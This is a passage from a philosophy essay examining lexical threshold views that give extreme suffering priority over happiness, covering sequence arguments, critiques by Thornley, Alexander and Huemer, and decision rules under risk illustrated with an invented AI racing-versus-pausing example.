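The agony premise is itself a lexical claim, so the argument won't persuade anyone who distrusts all such claims. It is strongest against people who think that torture outranks mild misery but that enough joy could still make up for torture. The argument concerns whole lives, so it doesn't support Bergman's suggestion that an hour of cluster headache could cross the threshold.

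### The sequence argument

The usual argument against thresholds moves from torture to something trivial in steps too small to object to. One version uses headaches, some of which could in theory be as painful as torture.

1. Start with one headache as bad as torture, and give it an intensity of 100,000.
2. Five headaches at 99,999 are worse, because they are hardly any milder and there are five times as many.
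3. Twenty-five headaches at 99,998 are worse than those five.
4. Continue in the same way. After 99,900 steps the intensity is down to 100, which is an ordinary headache, and the number of headaches is 5^99,900, which has nearly 70,000 digits.
5. By transitivity, that many ordinary headaches are worse than the torture.
6. Some amount of happiness can offset one ordinary headache, so enough happiness can offset all of them. It can therefore offset the torture.

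The obvious way to resist the argument is to reject some part of step 4. If the threshold is at 10,000, then one headache at 10,001 is worse than any number of headaches at 9,999, even though nobody could feel the difference.

Ord makes the same complaint in a passage quoted by Knutsson (2016). He claims that believers in a threshold have to accept one of three things: that a very slight rise in intensity can make suffering infinitely worse, that one more pinprick can make things infinitely worse, or that there is some tiny improvement to the world that no amount of happiness could bring about.

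Knutsson replies that "infinitely worse" is Ord's addition. A defender of a threshold only needs to say that some suffering is worse than any number of certain other things. Knutsson also denies that the line has to be sharp, since people can tell who is bald without believing that a single hair makes the difference.

The comparison with baldness is less helpful than it looks. Thornley, in *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology*, cites a reply from the philosophers Toby Handfield and Wlodek Rabinowicz. Even if there is no fact about where the line falls, there is still a life somewhere in the sequence that outranks any number of almost identical ones. Vagueness about its location doesn't make that much easier to believe. (Some non-classical logics might avoid this result, but Thornley sets them aside.)

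Knutsson's third reply is that the value of happiness might have a ceiling, say a million units. Happiness could then offset 500,000 units of suffering, but never two million. Someone who defends a threshold this way can accept the first five steps, including the claim that enough ordinary headaches are worse than torture, and object only to step 6, because happiness that can offset one headache may not be able to offset 5^99,900 of them.

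A ceiling on the value of happiness preserves the claim that happiness can't offset torture, and it does so without any jump between neighbouring pains. But its defenders have to accept that no amount of joy could offset a large enough number of mild headaches. They also have to give up separability, since another joyful life adds less value when there are already many.

### A sequence without a jump

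Vinding offers a way to hold that torture outranks headaches as well as happiness. It relies on restating for bads a result that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz proved about goods. In a series of bads ordered from worst to mildest, a single instance of the worst can outweigh any number of the mildest, even though no bad in the series outweighs the next one in this way.

Suppose that three minutes of torment are worse than any number of stubbed toes, but one minute isn't. Vinding's sequence then has four members:

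one stubbed toe, one minute of torment, two minutes of torment, three minutes of torment.

- Enough stubbed toes are worse than one minute of torment.
- Enough separate minutes of torment, say three, are worse than two minutes.
- Two lots of two minutes are worse than three minutes.
- But no number of stubbed toes is worse than three minutes.

Even if no amount of the mildest suffering is worse than the most severe, enough of each kind can still be worse than the next more severe kind. Suppose that a million stubbed toes are worse than one minute of torment, but no number of stubbed toes is worse than three minutes of it. A critic could replace the three minutes with four, then with five separate minutes, and then swap each of those five for a million stubbed toes. If every swap made things worse, five million stubbed toes would be worse than three minutes of torment, which contradicts the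 assumption. So at least one swap doesn't make things worse, even though each exchanges one minute of torment for a million stubbed toes. Whether the exchange makes things worse therefore depends on how much other torment there is, which violates separability.

Within a single life that is a minor drawback, because each minute of suffering wears down the same victim. Another of Vinding's examples also works best within one life. Enough stubbed toes might be worse than any amount of torture by one method, while three methods used at once cause unbearable suffering that no number of stubbed toes could match. Between different people, the drawback is that faraway or long-dead victims affect what we should do now, as Nebel and Mogensen describe.

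Vinding's reply has another problem, which is hard to see in the short sequence because its first step is already a large one, from a stubbed toe to torment. In the headache sequence, where intensity falls by one unit at a time, something like a jump has to remain. If any amount of each headache could be outweighed by enough of the next one down, then by transitivity any amount of torture could be outweighed by enough ordinary headaches. So, assuming completeness, there must be two neighbours where some number of the worse headache outweighs any number of the milder one. That number might be three or three thousand instead of one. This is easier to accept than a line that a single instance can cross, but it's still a large difference in importance between two headaches that feel almost the same.

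### A problem for both sides

Thornley thinks lexical views that keep transitivity and separability face a more serious problem with bad lives than with good ones. The example is a sequence of lives that starts with an awful one and ends with one almost worth living, where each life differs from the last only by something like one extra second of pleasure. If a lexical view ranks every pair of populations, it implies that at some point in the sequence a single life is worse than a trillion lives with one more second of pleasure each.

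A defender of a threshold can say that a small change in what happens in a life sometimes makes a large difference to how good that life is. Losing the last of one's autonomy might be such a change. Thornley thinks this only hides the problem, because what happens in the two lives is still nearly identical.

The defender could instead leave the two populations unranked, but this would be an odd kind of incompleteness. A job of 39 hours and 59 minutes a week is better than a 40-hour job at the same salary. As the salary for the 40-hour job rises, there may be a range where neither job is better, but a large enough raise makes the 40-hour job better. By contrast, adding more of the slightly milder bad lives can take that population from better to unranked, but no number of them makes it worse than the single life on the other side of the threshold. Thornley calls this radical incompleteness.

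Much the same choice arises for rival views. Philosophers call a view Archimedean if enough of a lesser good or bad can always outweigh a greater one. Classical utilitarianism is the standard example. Thornley starts with a long, turbulent life whose highs just outweigh its lows and adds one second of pain at a time. If the view ranks every population, then at some point one more second turns the life from good to neutral or bad. Any number of lives without that extra second is then better than any number of lives with it.

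An Archimedean can avoid this by saying that lives in the middle are neither good, bad nor exactly neutral, so a population with such lives added can't be ranked against the original. But given a plausible further assumption, some number of these lives would be neither worse than the best heaven anyone can describe nor better than the worst hell. Thornley concludes that the lexical dilemma gives us little reason to prefer an Archimedean view.

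That is right about the form of the problem, so critics can't reject thresholds merely because one second sometimes makes all the difference. But much less is at stake at the Archimedean jump. A barely good life and an exactly neutral one are both worth about nothing, so it matters little if one barely good life ranks above a trillion neutral ones. At a suffering threshold, the lives on both sides are terrible, and it matters a great deal how many people live them.

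### One hour against two trillion lives

Alexander, in *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism*, compares one person whose suffering is just above the threshold with a billion people whose suffering is just below it. If intensity sets the threshold, the billion people suffering is the better outcome, however many people are added. Alexander compares this to a mugging. Someone who threatens to put one person through extreme suffering could demand that we inflict suffering just below the threshold on a million others, and then on ten more, and we would never have a reason to refuse.

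A commenter on Bergman's essay proposed an even harder trade. In world A, someone endures 70 years of extreme suffering, after which a trillion people and a trillion pigs live happily. World B has one hour less of extreme suffering, but all the people and pigs suffer just below the threshold. S is about 613,000 hours in A and one hour less in B, so the (S, H) model ranks B above A. This implies that we should replace two trillion happy lives with lives of near-agony to spare someone one hour of extreme suffering.

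Alexander thinks this trade is worse than the ones classical utilitarians have to accept, because they allow torture in return for a great deal of happiness, whereas this trade brings more suffering and no happiness. Bergman objected that calling it "more suffering" begs the question, since the two sides disagree about which worlds contain more suffering in the sense that matters. That's fair, but the trade looks just as bad if we drop the phrase and only count the people and describe what they feel.

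Bergman had three replies to the two-trillion trade:

- Bergman was much surer that happiness can't offset torture than about how to trade one kind of suffering for another. Perhaps some view could rule out the torture deal and still prefer A.
- If the perfectly rational egoist would choose A, then A is better, whatever the formal model implies.
- Suffering that crosses the line may feel radically different from suffering that doesn't, in which case it's misleading to say that the people in B are "just below" it.

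It is hard to find a view that rules out the torture deal but prefers A. Suppose that a trillion cases of suffering just below the line are at least as bad as one extreme hour. Some amount of happiness can offset each case, so a trillion times that amount can offset all of them. It could then offset the extreme hour too, which a threshold view denies. So a defender who keeps completeness, transitivity and separability has to accept trades such as a trillion cases just below the line to avoid one extreme hour. The same reasoning applies to the egoist, who can't consistently refuse every amount of happiness for an extreme hour and also prefer that hour to some number of cases just below the line.

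The remaining claim is that the two kinds of suffering feel radically different. Replying to Alexander, Bergman pointed out that if we start from 1 and subtract 1/3, then 1/9, then 1/27 and so on, we never get down to 0.2. In the same way, agony could become milder at every step without ever falling below the threshold. But the analogy works only if the steps keep shrinking. If we cool a fire by one degree at a time, we get from agony to mild warmth in a finite number of steps, so Bergman must hold that one of those degrees makes an enormous difference to how the fire feels.

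Pain does sometimes seem to behave like that. The commenter who proposed the two-trillion trade pointed out that people can tolerate water at 35 °C for a very long time, but it rapidly becomes harder to bear above about 40 °C. This may be because the nerve endings that detect painful heat only start firing around that temperature. The increase in pain might be quite smooth if plotted against their firing instead of the temperature.

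Bergman admits that if small physical changes only ever make small differences to how suffering feels, that more or less disproves the claim that some suffering can't be offset. After more thought, Bergman lost confidence in the other two replies and reported moving part of the way towards "just being wrong on the metaphysical claim". Bergman remained unsure whether there is a radical difference in feeling.

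### A finite but enormous price

Several critics recommend giving up the threshold but keeping most of its practical implications. Someone could hold that it takes trillions upon trillions of years of bliss to offset a single second of cluster headache. This person would make almost the same choices as a believer in a threshold, but could also say that enough suffering at a slightly lower level is worse than one hour of extreme suffering.

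This is the best alternative to a threshold for people who find both the torture deal and the two-trillion trade unacceptable, but only if the worst pain isn't too many times as bad as a trivial one. Another commenter calculated that if the ratio is 10^50, there are fifty levels between the two pains, each ten times as bad as the last. If it is 10^(10^10), there are ten billion such levels. Pain ten levels higher is ten billion times as bad, so we should give everyone on Earth an excruciating headache to spare one person a headache ten levels worse, even though a difference of ten levels out of ten billion would be hard to notice. A large enough finite ratio therefore leads to much the same trade as the two-trillion one.

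### Which versions the objections reach

A defender might avoid Alexander's trade by applying the threshold to total suffering, so that enough milder suffering also crosses it. Alexander replies that if the total were just below the threshold, one more small pain, such as stepping on a Lego brick, would push it over. Preventing that pain would then matter more than any amount of joy for billions of people. Whether the total has already crossed the threshold could also depend on whether someone broke a leg ten thousand years ago, or in another galaxy.

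Requiring a minimum duration doesn't help either. If agony must last an unbroken hour to cross the threshold, one person's 60 minutes of agony is worse than 59 minutes of the same agony for each of a trillion people.

Under Nebel's incomplete ordering, inflicting near-agony on two trillion victims to prevent a single hour of extreme suffering makes the world neither better nor worse, as long as an hour is too small a difference to decide the comparison. But inflicting it would still be permissible, and once the difference in extreme suffering is large enough, preventing it is again better, however much suffering below the line that causes.

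Views on which importance changes by degrees are the most defensible. On these views, each state of suffering outranks the next only slightly, so they avoid the objection that a tiny increase in pain can't matter so much, which applies only to abrupt thresholds. But someone using such a view to make decisions would need a rule for intermediate cases, such as when one person's state outranks that of a trillion others to degree 0.3.

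Doubts about whether anyone can imagine enough happiness apply to all these versions, because each implies that no amount would outweigh the worst suffering. The headache sequence also applies to all of them, in a weaker form. Defenders of any version have to either deny that the sequence leads all the way from torture to an ordinary headache or explain why joy can't offset that many headaches. A ceiling on happiness is one such explanation. Someone who wants to rank every pair of futures can still use the (S, H) model, but then has to accept its trade against two trillion lives.

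## Ranking risky options, and how close the result comes to maximin

The (S, H) model ranks futures, but people deciding whether to race or pause are choosing between policies, each of which could lead to many futures. People who hold a threshold view agree that three units of extreme suffering are worse than one, but they can't infer from this whether a 50% chance of three units is worse than one unit for certain.

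They need a rule that combines outcomes with probabilities. One idea is to give extreme suffering infinite negative value and then take probability-weighted averages as usual. *How to Model Lexical Priority* (Smith 2025) illustrates the problem with a doctor who has three drugs for a patient's otherwise fatal disease. Each drug would cure the disease but might kill the patient, with probabilities of 20%, 1% and one in 100 million. If a death is infinitely bad, so is any chance of a death, because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity. The rule therefore ranks all three drugs as equally bad, and no better than letting the patient die untreated.

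### The standard rule

The usual solution keeps extreme suffering and ordinary welfare as separate numbers and averages each of them. If policy A leads to outcome o with probability p(o), its expected amounts are

S̄(A) = Σ p(o) · S(o) and H̄(A) = Σ p(o) · H(o).

Policy A is better than policy B if

- S̄(A) < S̄(B), or
- S̄(A) = S̄(B) and H̄(A) > H̄(B).

This is the original pair ordering with expected amounts in place of actual ones. If we count deaths instead of extreme suffering, the expected numbers of deaths for the doctor's three drugs are 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001, so the doctor should give the third.

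Vinding (2022), in *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*, suggests that someone completely uncertain how an action would affect extreme suffering can still decide by its effect on mild suffering. That's sensible, but it adds to the rule, because not knowing which of two amounts is larger is different from knowing that they are equal.

### The axiom that the rule gives up

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, gives each outcome a number and recommends the gamble with the highest average. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences fit this pattern if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Two of these are completeness and transitivity, applied to gambles. The third, independence, means that if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when we mix both with the same chance of some third outcome.

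The fourth axiom is continuity. As Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defines it, if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that

XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ,

where XpZ is a gamble that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise. In other words, nothing is so bad that people should refuse every chance of it, however small, when they could gain something by accepting.

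Gustafsson imagines someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death. Continuity requires this person to accept some tiny risk of death for a good enough chance of the second candy bar. Smith points out that many of us would drive to a pharmacy for a friend's headache pills, even though the drive might kill somebody, so this requirement may be less reckless than it sounds.

The standard rule violates continuity. Let X be a happy world at (0, 1,000,000), Y a barely happy one at (0, 1), and Z a world with one unit of extreme suffering, at (1, 0). A gamble that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise has expected extreme suffering of 1 − p. Y has none, so the rule ranks Y above the gamble for every p below 1. Someone who instead gave each unit of extreme suffering a weight of a trillion would prefer the gamble once the chance of Z fell below about one in a million.

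The rule satisfies the other three axioms. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that people who satisfy those three still rank gambles by their averages, but may need a list of numbers for each outcome instead of a single one, with the lists compared in dictionary order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates and extends his theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered utilities of this kind, according to *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory* (2025). So a threshold view can keep nearly all of expected utility theory if it drops the assumption that one number per outcome is enough.

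### Why nobody can pump the rule for money

Decision theorists often defend an axiom by arguing that anyone who violates it can be exploited through a "money pump". For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A, and will end up with A again but less money.

No finite series of offers can do this to someone who follows the standard rule. The rule ranks every complete plan for responding to the offers, including refusing them all, and ranks paying for something below keeping it for free. Because the rule satisfies independence, a plan that was best at the start remains best when only part of it is left, so the person has no reason to abandon it halfway.

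Gustafsson thinks that rationality requires all four axioms, but has only "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity. Suppose someone faces a one-in-a-billion chance of an hour of agony and can pay $1,000 to remove it. On the standard rule they should pay, however small the chance, at least if spending the money has no effect on anyone's extreme suffering. A seller can therefore collect $1,000 while being almost certain that the buyer would have avoided the agony without paying.

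People who buy insurance also usually get nothing back, but they stop buying if the risk shrinks and the price doesn't. Paying the same price for an ever smaller benefit does seem fanatical, and tiny risks are a serious problem for threshold views. But each payment does lower the buyer's chance of agony. Gustafsson concedes that a ban on such near-exploitation may be less plausible than a ban on sure losses, and that infinite differences in preference might justify paying. Defenders and critics of thresholds disagree about whether such differences can be reasonable, so this argument can't settle their dispute.

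### Racing and pausing with invented numbers

The following example uses invented numbers to compare the standard rule with maximin. In it, ordinary welfare is the same whether or not the extreme suffering occurs.

| | Racing | Pausing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of extreme suffering | 4% | 1% |
| Units of extreme suffering if it occurs | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Expected extreme suffering | 40 | 30 |
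| Ordinary welfare | +10,000 | +1,000 |

On the standard rule, pausing is better because 30 is less than 40. Maximin ignores the percentages and compares only the worst cases. These are 1,000 units for racing and 3,000 for pausing, so maximin favours racing.

Someone who gives each unit of extreme suffering a finite weight w values racing at 10,000 − 40w and pausing at 1,000 − 30w. Pausing comes out ahead if

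1,000 − 30w > 10,000 − 40w,

which simplifies to w > 900. A person who counts a unit of extreme suffering as 500 times as important as a unit of happiness would therefore race, and one who counts it as 1,000 times as important would pause.

Three changes to the example show how the rules differ.

| Change | Standard rule | Maximin | Weight of 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | pause | race | pause |
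| Racing brings +1,000,000 ordinary welfare | pause | race | race |
| Pausing has a 2% chance of its 3,000 units | race | race | race |
| Racing has a 0.5% chance of 4,000 units | race | pause | race |

People who call a threshold view "near-maximin" can only mean that ordinary welfare doesn't affect the ranking. Adding a trillion units of ordinary welfare to racing would not change the verdict of either the standard rule or maximin. But only the standard rule takes probabilities into account. Doubling the risk under pausing raises its expected extreme suffering from 30 to 60, which is enough to make the standard rule favour racing instead. Maximin would favour racing even if pausing had only a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to 3,000 units of extreme suffering.

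Probabilities also matter when it's unclear who can suffer. Vinding imagines a choice between helping a billion small creatures, each with a 10% chance of being capable of extreme suffering, and a million larger ones, each with a 51% chance. The expected number capable of extreme suffering is 100 million in the first group and 510,000 in the second, so helping the small creatures does far more good in expectation, even though they probably can't suffer that badly. Vinding warns that probability estimates can be unreliable and recommends checking such calculations against other rules of thumb.

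The standard rule also assumes that 3,000 units of extreme suffering are exactly three times as bad as 1,000, which Hausner's theorem doesn't require. The first number on each outcome's list could rise faster than the amount of suffering, for instance with its square. The expected badness would then be 40,000 for racing (4% of 1,000²) and 90,000 for pausing (1% of 3,000²), so racing would be better. Because racing is four times as likely to lead to extreme suffering, it becomes the better option once 3,000 units are more than four times as bad as 1,000. A threshold view can therefore be more or less cautious about the very worst outcomes while satisfying the same three axioms.

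### Adding worse and worse tiers

A view with several thresholds comes closer to maximin. Suppose the suffering that might follow a pause is of a still worse kind, so that one unit of it is worse than any amount of the suffering that might follow racing. Each outcome then needs three numbers, and the rule first minimises the expected amount of the worst kind. That amount is 0 for racing and 30 for pausing, so racing now ranks higher, as it does under maximin, despite its 40 expected units of less terrible suffering.

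We could continue until every possible outcome that is worse than another had its own tier. The result is a rule Gustafsson calls Stochastic Leximin. Under this rule, we find the worst outcome that two gambles don't make equally likely, and choose the gamble that gives it the smaller probability. (The printed definition has "greater" instead of "smaller", which must be a slip.) If one gamble's worst case is worse than the other's, this rule agrees with maximin, because only the first gamble gives that outcome any probability.

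Maximin and Stochastic Leximin differ when two policies have the same worst outcome but different chances of it. If racing and pausing could both lead to that outcome, with a 1% chance under one and a 90% chance under the other, maximin ranks them equally, but Stochastic Leximin ranks the policy with the 1% chance higher.

Ties like this are probably common. In 1975 the economist John Harsanyi offered a well-known counterexample to maximin, in which a New Yorker with a terrible job gets a wonderful offer in Chicago. Maximin seems to require staying in New York because the plane might crash, but someone who stays could die just as horribly in a fire. Once we list everything that could happen, the worst cases may well be equally bad, and then maximin ranks the two choices equally. Nobody can rule out a future of mass torture under either racing or pausing, so maximin may also rank those two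 equally. Comparing the next-worst cases doesn't break the tie if both policies could lead to the same outcomes with different probabilities.

Maximin also violates independence. If we add to both options in the original example a 1% chance of an unrelated disaster, with 5,000 units of extreme suffering and the same ordinary welfare either way, the worst cases become identical. Maximin then no longer favours racing, even though the new risk has nothing to do with the choice. The standard rule still favours pausing, with 79.7 expected units of extreme suffering against 89.6 for racing. Stochastic Leximin satisfies independence too, and Gustafsson cites a proof that its followers can't be money-pumped into a sure loss. So even someone who accepts a great many tiers of suffering needn't adopt maximin itself.

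### Minimising extreme suffering without forbidding all risk of it

Under the standard rule, a threshold view selects the option with the lowest expected amount of extreme suffering. That option is always permissible, though it may still be terrible. This differs from a ban on any action that might cause extreme suffering, which would forbid every option if all of them carried some risk. Under such a ban, the doctor couldn't give any of the three drugs or leave the patient untreated. A government couldn't race, pause or do nothing, because each might lead to extreme suffering.

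A more moderate alternative is to limit expected extreme suffering and get as much ordinary welfare as possible within that limit. In the invented example, a limit of 50 units allows both policies, so racing is chosen because it produces more ordinary welfare. A limit of 20 forbids both. A limit of 35 allows pausing but not racing, though a government could do better than pausing by tossing a coin to choose between them. A 50% chance of each policy gives exactly 35 expected units of extreme suffering and 5,500 expected units of ordinary welfare, compared with 1,000 from pausing for certain.

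Shakerinava and colleagues point out that rules with a limit of this kind may require people to randomise, because they violate independence as well as continuity. If the government tosses a coin and it comes up for racing, the government must carry out a policy that the limit would have forbidden it to choose directly. The standard rule never requires a coin toss, since a mixture of two policies can't have less expected extreme suffering than the better one.

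### The precautionary principle as a lexical rule

Environmental and health regulators use the precautionary principle, which has much the same structure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* summarises it as "better safe than sorry", meaning that people should take measures against a harm even when it's uncertain whether it will occur. Critics have argued that no version of the principle is a coherent decision rule. The philosophers Bartha, DesRoches and Steel responded with a version based on lexical utilities. Stefánsson's *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (2024) sets out and criticises their version.

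In their model, a harm threshold separates catastrophes from all other outcomes. The first utility, u₁, is −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for any other outcome. The second, u₂, measures ordinary costs and benefits. An option's average u₁ is therefore minus its probability of catastrophe. The model ranks options by that probability, lowest first, and uses ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. Shakerinava and colleagues derive the same rule from an axiom they call Safety First, which says that a gamble with any chance of a critically unsafe outcome is worse than every safe gamble.

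If any amount of extreme suffering is a catastrophe, this model favours pausing in the invented example, because the chance of catastrophe is 1% under pausing and 4% under racing. The model doesn't account for how much suffering there would be, so it would still favour pausing if the possible 3,000 units under pausing rose to 5,000. The standard rule would then favour racing, because pausing would have 50 expected units of suffering against 40 for racing.

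*Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (Steel and Bartha 2023) extends the model to several catastrophic risks. If the catastrophes are equally bad and more than one can happen, the extended model minimises their expected number. If each unit of extreme suffering counts as one catastrophe, this is the standard rule. The model still minimises only the probability of catastrophe when the catastrophes are "terminal", meaning that nothing that happens afterwards makes any difference. Extinction may be terminal, but mass suffering isn't, since it could always last longer or spread to more victims.

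Bartha and DesRoches also defend lexical models on practical grounds. They argue that in some urgent decisions, nobody knows the probabilities and utilities well enough to apply ordinary expected utility theory, or even to tell whether continuity holds. A lexical model can still give a clear reason for precaution. Steel and Bartha add that it may produce better results than a model that needs precise probabilities, even if it isn't quite right in theory. This could justify using a lexical rule even if one doesn't believe in a threshold. But using the rule still requires knowing whether racing or pausing is less likely to lead to catastrophe, which may be the hardest thing to find out about them.

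Stefánsson criticizes the harm threshold. Suppose a government deciding whether to impose a lockdown during an epidemic counts x patients in intensive care as a catastrophe, but not x − 1. The experts present all predict at most x − 1 patients without a lockdown, and the economic benefits of staying open seem worth that risk. Then the least reliable expert arrives late and predicts x. There is now some chance of a catastrophe, so no economic benefit could justify staying open, even though the new prediction adds only one patient.

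The government could make the threshold vague, so that one more patient never turns an acceptable number into a catastrophe. But its preferences can then become circular. Each policy in a series might have one more patient than the last and enough extra economic gain to make up for it, so the government prefers each policy to the one before. But if the last policy is clearly catastrophic, the government also prefers the first policy to the last. It could avoid the circle by saying that in borderline cases neither option is permissible, but then it would sometimes have no permissible option. Stefánsson concludes that the model must have one of three problems: extreme sensitivity to tiny differences, circular choices or paralysis.

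The (S, H) model avoids the version of this problem about numbers of patients, because it counts every instance of extreme suffering, including the first. Stefánsson agrees that treating each death as a catastrophe is more plausible than treating x deaths as a catastrophe but not x − 1. But the same problem arises with intensity. Suppose each policy in a series makes one person's pain slightly worse than the policy before it and makes everyone else much happier. If no small increase in pain can cross a blurred threshold, each policy is better than the one before, and the series ends in pain so extreme that no happiness can make up for it.

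So a threshold view avoids money pumps only if its ranking has no cycles, and a blurred threshold can create cycles. The person could resolve in advance to stop at a certain policy, but Gustafsson argues that sticking to such a plan while preferring to abandon it would be irrational. Defenders such as Knutsson and Vinding have good reasons for rejecting a sharp line when they compare kinds of suffering. For someone who has to act, though, a sharp line may be the least bad of Stefánsson's three options, because it always allows a consistent choice even though its exact position is arbitrary.

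### Getting the same verdicts from a finite weight

Several critics prefer a finite but enormous weight on extreme suffering to a threshold, but the two lead to almost the same choices. Vinding suggests this may be because, if badness rises much faster than intensity, matching one instance of the most extreme suffering could take more mild suffering than the accessible universe will ever contain. Extreme suffering would then have priority over mild suffering in practice, though not in theory.

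In the invented example, any weight above 900 gives the threshold view's verdict. The general condition is

w > (ordinary welfare given up) / (expected extreme suffering avoided),

and here pausing gives up 9,000 units of ordinary welfare to avoid 10 expected units of extreme suffering. For any finite list of policies, some finite weight is large enough to pick the same one as the standard rule. Shakerinava and colleagues make a similar point about designing AI systems, where a single number may be enough if the designers know the environment in advance and it stays fixed.

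This kind of view satisfies continuity. With a finite weight, the most someone would pay to remove a risk shrinks with the risk, so Gustafsson's seller can't keep charging $1,000 for smaller and smaller reductions. The view also needs no harm threshold, so Stefánsson's trilemma doesn't arise.

Vinding also mentions the weaker possibility that the expected amount of extreme suffering in the future is so large that no physically possible amount of mild suffering could be worse. But this compares totals, and the choice between racing and pausing depends on how much each would change the total. Two policies might differ very little in how much extreme suffering they prevent, even if the total is enormous.

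A finite weight and a threshold lead to different choices when that difference is small enough. If pausing avoided only a billionth of an expected unit and gave up 9,000 units of ordinary welfare, the weight would have to exceed nine trillion for pausing to rank higher. Someone with a weight of a trillion would race, while the standard rule would still require a pause.

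## Tiny probabilities and small credences that decide everything

Almost anything a person does slightly changes the chance that someone ends up in agony. If every such change outranks all ordinary welfare, ordinary welfare hardly ever affects what anyone should do.

### Huemer's three options

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every view with lexical priority faces some version of this problem. Applied to suffering, the problem is a choice between two acts. One is certain to bring a great deal of happiness but has a probability p of causing extreme suffering, and the other is certain to do neither. A threshold view clearly forbids the first act when p is 1. For lower values of p, there are three options:

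- **React to every chance.** If p is above zero, no amount of happiness justifies the act.
- **React only to certainty.** If p is below 1, enough happiness justifies it.
- **React above a cut-off.** Enough happiness justifies the act if p is below some value t, but no amount does if p is above it.

Huemer thinks the first option makes a view absurdly demanding. If punishing an innocent person is always wrong, and any chance of doing so is unacceptable, the criminal courts have to close, because no court is ever certain of guilt. Views about value have a similar problem. Derek Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for the loss of Mozart's music. But paying almost anybody to train as an artist has some tiny chance of producing a masterpiece, so this view apparently implies that all charitable money should go to art and none to people in poverty.

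The art example is the closer parallel to a threshold view. The standard rule, which minimises expected extreme suffering, compares options and so never forbids all of them. Lee-Stronach (2018) uses this point to defend lexical views in *Morality Under Risk*, arguing that someone forced to play Russian roulette on a stranger with either five bullets or six should choose five. But the rule still requires giving up any amount of ordinary welfare for the smallest reduction in expected extreme suffering.

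The second option avoids these results, but the priority of extreme suffering would then never affect a real decision, because nobody is ever certain that a policy will lead to torture. Even a 99.9% chance of torture would be acceptable in return for enough joy.

A cut-off sounds like common sense, but it gives inconsistent advice. Suppose it is 1%, and two independent acts each carry a 0.9% risk of extreme suffering and bring enormous benefits. Each act is permissible whether or not anyone performs the other. The chance that at least one of them causes extreme suffering is

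1 − 0.991² ≈ 1.8%,

so performing both is forbidden. This violates a principle that Huemer calls "Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong". With a hundred such acts, the chance of extreme suffering is about 60%.

Precautions raise the same problem in reverse. In another of Huemer's examples, a donor could support two artists, and each artist's chance of producing a masterpiece is just below the cut-off. Supporting only one seems a mistake when the money could help the poor, but supporting both seems obligatory. Similarly, two safety measures might each be too minor to justify a large sacrifice of happiness, while both together would justify any sacrifice of happiness.

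A government could try to apply the cut-off to all its acts together. It would then have to decide whether to include the acts of earlier governments or other countries. If it includes everything, the total risk of extreme suffering is already far above 1%, so no further risk falls below the cut-off, which in practice is the same as the first option.

### Accepting every chance

Bergman tried to avoid the first option, failed, and accepts it, holding that people should pursue any reduction in the probability of extreme suffering, however small. The argument starts from standard utilitarian theory, in which multiplying both sides of a comparison by the same positive number doesn't change which side is better.

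One hypothetical package contains a guaranteed blissful life and a one-in-ten-billion chance of a lifetime of extreme torture. Multiplying both by ten billion gives a second package, with ten billion blissful lives and one certain lifetime of torture. The first package is good if and only if the second is. A threshold view rejects the second, so it should also reject the first.

The multiplication treats many gambles as equivalent to their average result. If ten billion people each took the gamble independently, there would be about a 37% chance that nobody was tortured and a 26% chance that at least two people were. This is equivalent to one certain case only if we go by the expected amount of extreme suffering, which the standard rule already does but someone who prefers a cut-off does not.

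The equivalence also works in the other direction. Most people think a blissful life is well worth a one-in-ten-billion risk of torture. If they are right, ten billion blissful lives can make up for one tortured life. Bergman's argument therefore shows that we must accept both judgments or reject both, but it gives us no reason to reject them unless we already find the second unacceptable.

Bergman also points out that on some theories in physics, such as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, small probabilities correspond to suffering that definitely occurs somewhere. That might make a remote risk feel more real, but on the same theories the blissful outcomes would be just as real.

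One commenter on Bergman's essay objected that the view has strange implications for everyday choices. Someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream would have to work out which flavour leads to less expected extreme suffering, perhaps because one supply chain involves slightly more dangerous work. The customer could consider which flavour tastes nicer only if the two amounts were exactly equal.

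Vinding replies to this kind of worry by appealing to indirect effects and uncertainty. Ordinary comforts can affect how well people work to prevent severe suffering, so giving priority to preventing it doesn't have to mean neglecting those comforts. When people have no idea which option would reduce extreme suffering more, they can decide by milder effects. Time is also limited, and comparing ice creams for an hour takes time away from anything more likely to prevent agony.

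This makes the view much easier to live with, but the appeal to indirect effects changes the reason for enjoying things. The customer may choose the tastier flavour because pleasure keeps them productive, and the taste matters in its own right only in a tie. The appeal to uncertainty lets taste matter for its own sake but needs a rule for cases where the evidence is unclear.

Suppose two experts disagree about three policies, and nobody knows which expert to trust. A natural rule for comparing any two of the policies is to prefer the one that causes less extreme suffering if the experts agree on which one that is, and otherwise to prefer the one with greater ordinary welfare.

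| Policy | Expected extreme suffering, first expert | Expected extreme suffering, second expert | Ordinary welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 3 | 300 |
| B | 0.5 | 4 | 200 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 100 |

The experts disagree about whether A or B would cause less extreme suffering, so ordinary welfare decides and A beats B. B beats C for the same reason. But both experts expect less extreme suffering from C than from A, so C beats A, and the preferences form a cycle. Averaging the experts' estimates would break the cycle, but then ordinary welfare would again almost never count. The problem matters little when choosing ice cream, but it could affect a choice between AI policies about which experts disagree.

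### The sequence argument with probabilities

The plain sequence argument moves from torture to an ordinary headache by small reductions in intensity. In the 2025 debate on Bergman's essay, a critic proposed a version that uses small increases in probability instead. The example below uses illustrative numbers.

1. Start with a world in which one person suffers for an hour at an intensity just below the threshold, and enough other people are happy to make the world better than an empty one.
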